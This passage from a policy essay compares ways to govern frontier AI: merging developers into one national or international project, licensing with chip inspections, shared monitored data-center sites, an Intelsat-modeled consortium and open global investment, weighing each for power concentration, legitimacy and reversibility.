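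The third premise is the most speculative. Forethought imagines the project automating more than 99 percent of the economy, quickly building its own army and disarming other powers without bloodshed. Whether this could happen depends on how fast AI improves and for how long, and on how much the project can do without outside suppliers. If other countries recognized the danger early enough, they could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until they got access to the model weights.

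A government can usually take over a domestic company that becomes too powerful, because it has far more force. Nobody has that advantage over the government's own project. The president could also supervise one project more closely than five. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the Supreme Court could hardly judge whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if it didn't know how the systems were trained or what they were doing.

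Better design might make the project more legitimate. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Congress could require it to publish its capabilities and risk analyses, and forbid it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. Forethought considers these protections weaker than real competition. A company with competitors loses customers if it stops offering good products, whereas a monopoly can drop such rules when its policy changes. Once the project is very powerful, it may also ignore them.

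The argument matters a great deal even if it is unlikely to be right. If each of its four premises had a 50 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, there would be about a 6 percent chance that all four were true. That is a very high risk of permanent dictatorship to accept in exchange for stronger enforcement of a hold.

The same argument applies to a private company that pulls far ahead, since its chief executive or largest shareholders could end up in charge. Forethought would therefore prefer a government project to a private one in this scenario, which counts against a commercial merger in particular. Keeping developers separate spreads power only if they stay close in capability, which a shared ceiling is meant to ensure. Kokotajlo still calls several frontier companies in one country "a monopoly waiting to happen", because their government could nationalize them all.

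### The same danger in a licensing authority

An authority that grants training licenses and can shut off chips also holds concentrated power, though of a different kind.

| | Leaders of a merged project | Licensing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Can they use the strongest AI? | Yes | Only with a developer's help |
| Can they stop other developers? | Only if they also control chips outside the project | Yes |
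| How could they favor their allies? | Give them better access to the AI | Refuse licenses to their allies' rivals |
| Who could resist? | The project's staff and any board above its leaders | Developers, courts and, under a treaty, other governments |

If the authority refused licenses to nine out of ten companies, the tenth would be a merged project in all but name.

In the discussion of 1a3orn's critique of Plan A, a commenter argued that any plan that controls AI without concentrating power has a similar version that keeps the controls and drops the safeguards. The governments and companies carrying out the plan would always prefer that version, the commenter said, because it would give them more power. For Plan A, one such version would drop the privacy rules. The commenter thinks only a complete shutdown of AI development avoids the problem. Public pressure could in theory force governments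 to keep the safeguards, but the commenter is very pessimistic about that.

Kokotajlo had already conceded that this could happen to Plan A. The commenter's argument is strong, but it would also imply that no country can restrain its police, since any police force could keep its powers and ignore its limits. Some countries do restrain theirs, because officials who break the rules risk losing elections or lawsuits.

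Developers might help restrain a licensing authority, since they would keep their own staff, money and lawyers. But the Pentagon dispute suggests that relying on them would be risky. Rozenshtein notes that other leading companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. Employees of its competitors defended it in court, but the competitors themselves had a commercial reason to give in.

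Kokotajlo hopes that published research would expose a biased regulator, because people who could see what the companies were doing would notice when it punished one company and spared another for the same thing. Publication would make abuse visible but would not stop it. A stronger protection would make the controls depend on the safeguards. For example, the authority's power to refuse licenses could expire every two years unless Congress renewed it after an independent audit. However, a deadlocked Congress could then end the hold by accident.

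Even a badly behaved licensing authority would be further from unchecked rule than the leaders of a merged project, because it would first have to win over or seize a developer. The project's leaders would already have the chips, staff and models.

### Who settles what is forbidden

The managers of a merged project can settle disputes about dangerous research themselves, whereas separate countries have to agree. 1a3orn's main objection to the AI Futures Project's Plan A is that it gives countries no procedure for reaching agreement. In Plan A's story, countries ban a training method everywhere if most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

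1a3orn argues that the point of an agreement is to replace such contests with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes is supposed to do. Without such a procedure, a government might use the threat of destroying data centers to pursue unrelated goals. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for instance, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips. There is also little reason to expect the most powerful countries to make wise decisions about AI. The governments in the story do, but it is unclear whether this is meant as a prediction or only as something to hope for.

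The gap may be hard to fill. 1a3orn expects that any procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa, and doubts that either country would let others break a tie.

Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. He thinks even a loose arrangement would be better than the current situation.

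That is a reasonable defense of Plan A against having no deal. The defense is weaker on accountability, because leaders who settle a question by threatening each other don't have to justify the result to anyone. Formal procedures have limits too. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

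The objection is to Plan A, not to compute governance in general. MIRI's agreement sets out who decides and gives both the United States and China a veto. A deadlock over raising the ceiling does no harm, because the hold continues. But deadlock is dangerous when better algorithms make it necessary to lower the FLOP limit, because either country could then let capability rise by refusing to agree.

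Weighted votes would avoid some deadlocks. For a multinational project, Forethought suggests fixed voting shares that roughly reflect population. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Fixing the shares would keep a country from gaining votes by creating digital citizens. Governments could use the same system for licensing, but the United States and China would have to accept that others might outvote them.

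Within a single country, licensing is easier to hold to account than a merged project, because officials have to give reasons for a refusal and the company can appeal. But courts would mostly correct decisions that were too strict, because a company that is refused a license has more reason to sue than anyone has to challenge a license that should have been refused. Congress could let outside groups bring such challenges, as some environmental laws do. If the managers of a merged project approved a dangerous run, outsiders might never learn that there was a decision to challenge.

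### Who has agreed

The American public is clearer about wanting AI under control than about who should control it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents the October poll mentioned earlier. In that poll, 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent thought the speed about right and 8 percent too slow, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half gave the same importance to competing with China, the usual reason for a national project.

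However, 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. This is a problem for both routes, especially nationalization, because a national project would probably answer to the president. Congress could put a licensing agency under a bipartisan board, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let the president remove members of several such boards while they challenged their dismissals.

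Voluntary commitments have the consent of the companies that sign them, but they don't bind anyone else, and a company can withdraw when the commitment becomes expensive. A statute also binds companies that object, and its authority comes from elected representatives. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. So a licensing law might have the support of many of the people it would bind.

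Companies can also volunteer because they fear something worse. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observes that a legal power can get a result just by being available, without being used. A commitment a company makes under such a threat may involve less real consent than a law Congress has openly debated.

China already requires AI models to be registered and tested. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this system as part of the most extensive AI regulation in the world and finds that it has not dramatically slowed innovation. Licensing would therefore be less of a change for Chinese developers, though Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who impose it. Kokotajlo now regrets that Plan A has so little domestic regulation before the deal with China. He thinks the United States would be more likely to get a deal if it had already adopted a good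 version of the rules at home.

Controls on the chip supply would also bind countries that haven't agreed to the deal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also treated countries unequally, but those that gave up nuclear weapons signed it themselves, and it promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Forethought argues that countries outside an AGI project would need major benefits and credible assurances that its members would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal its model weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project.

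Kokotajlo points out that power over AI is already set to concentrate in the United States, and that having a few Chinese companies as well is little comfort to India. Under Plan A, other countries could send auditors to the data centers and build their own frontier companies, although the United States and China would set the ceiling. A purely American merged project could sell India access to its models, but India would have no say in how the project trained them and no domestic alternative if the project cut off access.

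## Arrangements that merge part of the work

Governments can merge frontier AI developers' chips, one stage of development, the ownership of the companies or the power to make decisions, and leave the rest separate.

People disagree about which of these arrangements count as mergers. A commenter on Forethought's note about merging Western projects argued that AI development is already centralized if regulators decide who may train which models, when and by what methods. A co-author replied that they used "centralized" only for a single project that does all the pre-training, because they were worried about sole control of such a powerful technology. By that definition, a strict licensing system does not centralize AI development, because the developers remain independent even though regulators decide what they may train.

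| Arrangement | What merges | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Gathered chips | The places where chips run | Companies, their models and the ownership of chips |
| Single pre-training body | The stage that produces new base models | Most post-training, products and customers |
| Project modeled on Intelsat | Decisions about frontier AI, and most frontier training | Member countries, and the companies that work under contract |
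| Open global investment | Part of the ownership | Management and, in one version, the companies themselves |

### Chips in shared sites

The mildest arrangement, which MIRI's agreement also uses, gathers chips in monitored sites but lets owners keep their chips. According to *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a draft treaty against superintelligence, large data centers could stay where they are.

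Governments could locate the large sites within days or weeks. Clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000. Clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Moving chips takes longer than finding them, because the receiving sites may need new buildings and power.

The drafters consider doing this in stages. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days to comply, owners of more than 10,000 would have another 30 days, and smaller owners would follow. Inspectors could improve their search methods along the way, but a government that wanted to cheat would also have more time to hide chips.

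Gathering the chips would remove much of the tracking that premise 2 assumes an authority can do. Inspectors would have to find the chips once and then guard a limited number of sites, instead of following each chip from owner to owner. They would still have to look for hidden clusters and check how the companies used the gathered chips.

Concentrating the chips creates a new risk of seizure. A government that wanted to nationalize AI development would find most of them already collected, with officials on site who could switch them off. The drafters also point out that concentrated chips are easier to destroy, which they see as useful against a country that persistently violates the treaty, but this would help any other attacker as well. Spreading the sites across several countries would prevent one government from taking all the chips, though each could still take those on its territory.

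The arrangement might be temporary. The drafters think engineers would need two to five years to develop chips that an authority could monitor remotely even if a capable government tried to tamper with them. Retrofitting existing chips might then take another one or two years if the authority was already tracking them. After that, owners could keep their chips wherever they liked.

### One body for pre-training

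Forethought suggests that a merged project could do only pre-training and safety testing, and share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. In a commenter's more detailed version, the merged body would pre-train models, assess them for catastrophic risks and do only the post-training it needed for those tasks. More than five companies would adapt its models, build products and sell access to them. The body could not sell anything to the public or lobby politicians, and no other Western developer could increase its effective compute for pre-training.

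This arrangement no longer needs the licensing part of premise 3 for pre-training. An authority would not have to judge competing applications, because any outside run above the current level would be a violation whatever its purpose. The authority would still have to revise the limit for outsiders as algorithms improved.

The weakness of having a single body do all the pre-training is that the companies would still control reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's o3 scored much higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index of capabilities, despite having roughly the same pre-training loss. Under this arrangement, a company might still have made most of that improvement by itself.

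A single pre-training body, like a cap on loss, would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments, where models practice tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Under this arrangement, half a dozen companies would build such environments in a hurry.

Another commenter on the Forethought note compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn that contains some disastrous ones, and concluded that fewer projects should draw. A single pre-training body reduces the number of draws only at the first stage, because each company that retrains the resulting model draws again. A hold would therefore also have to limit the companies' post-training, which would again require licensing and inspection. The body could instead do all the heavy reinforcement learning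 itself, but the companies would then do little more than sell its models.

The body could also become too powerful. The post-training it may do includes making AI agents for AI research, so it might have the best automated researchers in the world while everyone else waited for its models. As one remedy, Forethought suggests requiring any project with a large lead to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gap equals about two years of algorithmic progress. The rule would limit the body's lead, but it would also give thieves more copies of the weights to steal. The commenter who proposed the body conceded that nobody has yet shown how to limit its power reliably.

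### A project modeled on Intelsat

Intelsat was an international organization that owned a global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built such a system alone but wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union. Intelsat came about quickly, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an agreement two years later. By 1969 the satellites covered every continent.

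The members agreed quickly partly because the terms were temporary. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 percent at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. For important decisions it needed another 12.5 percent, which it could get only with some European support. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, it needed only another 8.5 percent for some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. Permanent terms followed in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent.

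Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as those companies would otherwise attempt.

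The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

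The founders' separate consent matters because the United States could otherwise reach a two-thirds majority by itself. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent and only the other 77 percent counted, the United States would have almost 68 percent of the votes. Yet the draft treaty text at the end of the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and omits the founders' consent.

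The project's members could order their contractor to stop at a certain capability however little compute it used, so a hold inside the project would not depend on premise 1, that limiting compute limits capability. The hold would still depend on compute for developers outside the project. Member countries could allow other training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to make sure the model could not automate much AI research.

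Non-members would remain in good standing if they did not attack members and verifiably stayed below the same threshold, unless they had permission to exceed it. In return they would receive part of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that didn't meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. This would give outsiders a reason to cooperate, which a simple ban does not. But losing trade would not stop a training run, and a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might accept the loss.

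The founders would also need protection from the United States, the project's largest owner, which would host half its computing power. Forethought therefore proposes two compute governance tools. Every founder would have a kill switch for the data centers. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine had to agree before anyone could use them.

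The project creates a new risk because it is meant to eventually build superintelligence, and its larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this risk because the project would then be able to pause for months at a time. However, China could join only as a non-founding member and might decide to race instead.

The temporary terms could also become permanent. The draft treaty would replace them within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat after a period when everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. If the American lead in AI grew, the United States would have much less reason to give up votes.

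A narrower project might meet less resistance from companies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and to encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether developers can technically separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones. If they can't, the project would have to control nearly all frontier development.

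### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would spread ownership instead of putting governments in charge of the work. One or more AI companies would sell shares to people and governments around the world, including America's rivals, perhaps capped at 20 percent for any one country. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If the United States wanted only one, it could require a license for AGI projects and issue only one.

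Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. Global stock ownership has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, against 0.96 for a project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. Both are extremely high, so the advantage is modest. Widespread ownership also doesn't guarantee widespread control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares have one vote and others have 1,000, so an investor with 1,000 of the high-vote shares could outvote the holders of 900,000 ordinary shares.

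If several companies remained, a hold would still need premises 1 to 5, because a company with a million shareholders can exceed a ceiling as easily as one with ten. Shared ownership might make those premises easier to meet, since investors with stakes in every company lose less when one company waits. With only one company, the hold would depend less on premise 6, that compute governance is less intrusive and more legitimate than consolidation. Existing owners could keep their property and foreigners could buy a stake, which would answer two of the main complaints about nationalization.

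But the new owners might oppose a hold. Bostrom wants influential people to invest so that they will resist expropriation, and they would probably also resist a ceiling that made their shares less valuable. The US government could still halt development until a company met safety standards, but Bostrom would place data centers abroad to make them harder to seize, which would also make them harder for one government to shut down.

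To protect investors, Bostrom would have a group of countries regularly send signed messages to the data centers, which would shut down if too few arrived. He intends this to stop the United States from seizing the company. The same countries could use it to help enforce a hold or ceiling, provided enough of them were willing to stop a company in which they had invested.

### What to build first

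Chip records and inspections are useful under all four arrangements, so governments can begin with them before deciding how much to merge. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses compute governance as a basis for both regulating separate companies and running a joint project among allies. According to MIRI, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately with existing technology, if governments let them in.

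MIRI also outlines how the United States and China might work up to its agreement. Each would first track chips and research at home. They would then exchange information about their most capable systems and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them only after these steps. Either government could abandon the process early without having dismantled its AI industry.

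A merger would be much harder to reverse. The US government could return the railroads in 1920 because each company still had its own tracks. Once researchers from five AI companies have worked together for a year, they can't unlearn each other's trade secrets. To restore competition, the merged project would have to hand weights, chips and staff to new rivals, and leaders who controlled the most powerful AI might refuse. A government that starts with licenses can still merge the developers later, and its inspectors will have learned which activities they can't supervise from outside.

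The case for keeping options open assumes there is time to use them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against small steps that merely make a later shutdown possible, on the grounds that the danger probably won't become much clearer before it is too late. This is a good reason to act quickly, but it supports strict controls on compute as much as it supports a merger.

A stronger argument for merging early is that it may be the only quick option if superintelligence is months away. Engineers would not have time to build chips that need a renewed license or to perfect automatic checks on training. A commenter on Forethought's note said that one project might be much easier to stop than many because fewer people would need convincing, and one of the note's authors agreed.

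That is true of a merged project that already exists. Creating one in an emergency would take legal authority and money, and the companies might sue. Meanwhile, the government could send inspectors to the largest data centers and, if it had the legal power, cut their electricity. Controlling compute is therefore probably a faster way to reach a complete stop than merging the developers.

The argument that a merger would be faster is stronger if alignment research has to continue during the hold, because a common management could start sorting projects on its first day. Congress could prepare for this by authorizing temporary common management of frontier training, with the companies keeping their shares and customers. The authority could expire after six months unless Congress renewed it, but by then the companies would have seen some of one another's secrets.

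Under a milder emergency plan in Forethought's series, the United States would pause frontier development for a month when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, and would invite other countries to draft treaties. The leading developers probably could not merge within a month, but that is enough time to put inspectors in their largest data centers.
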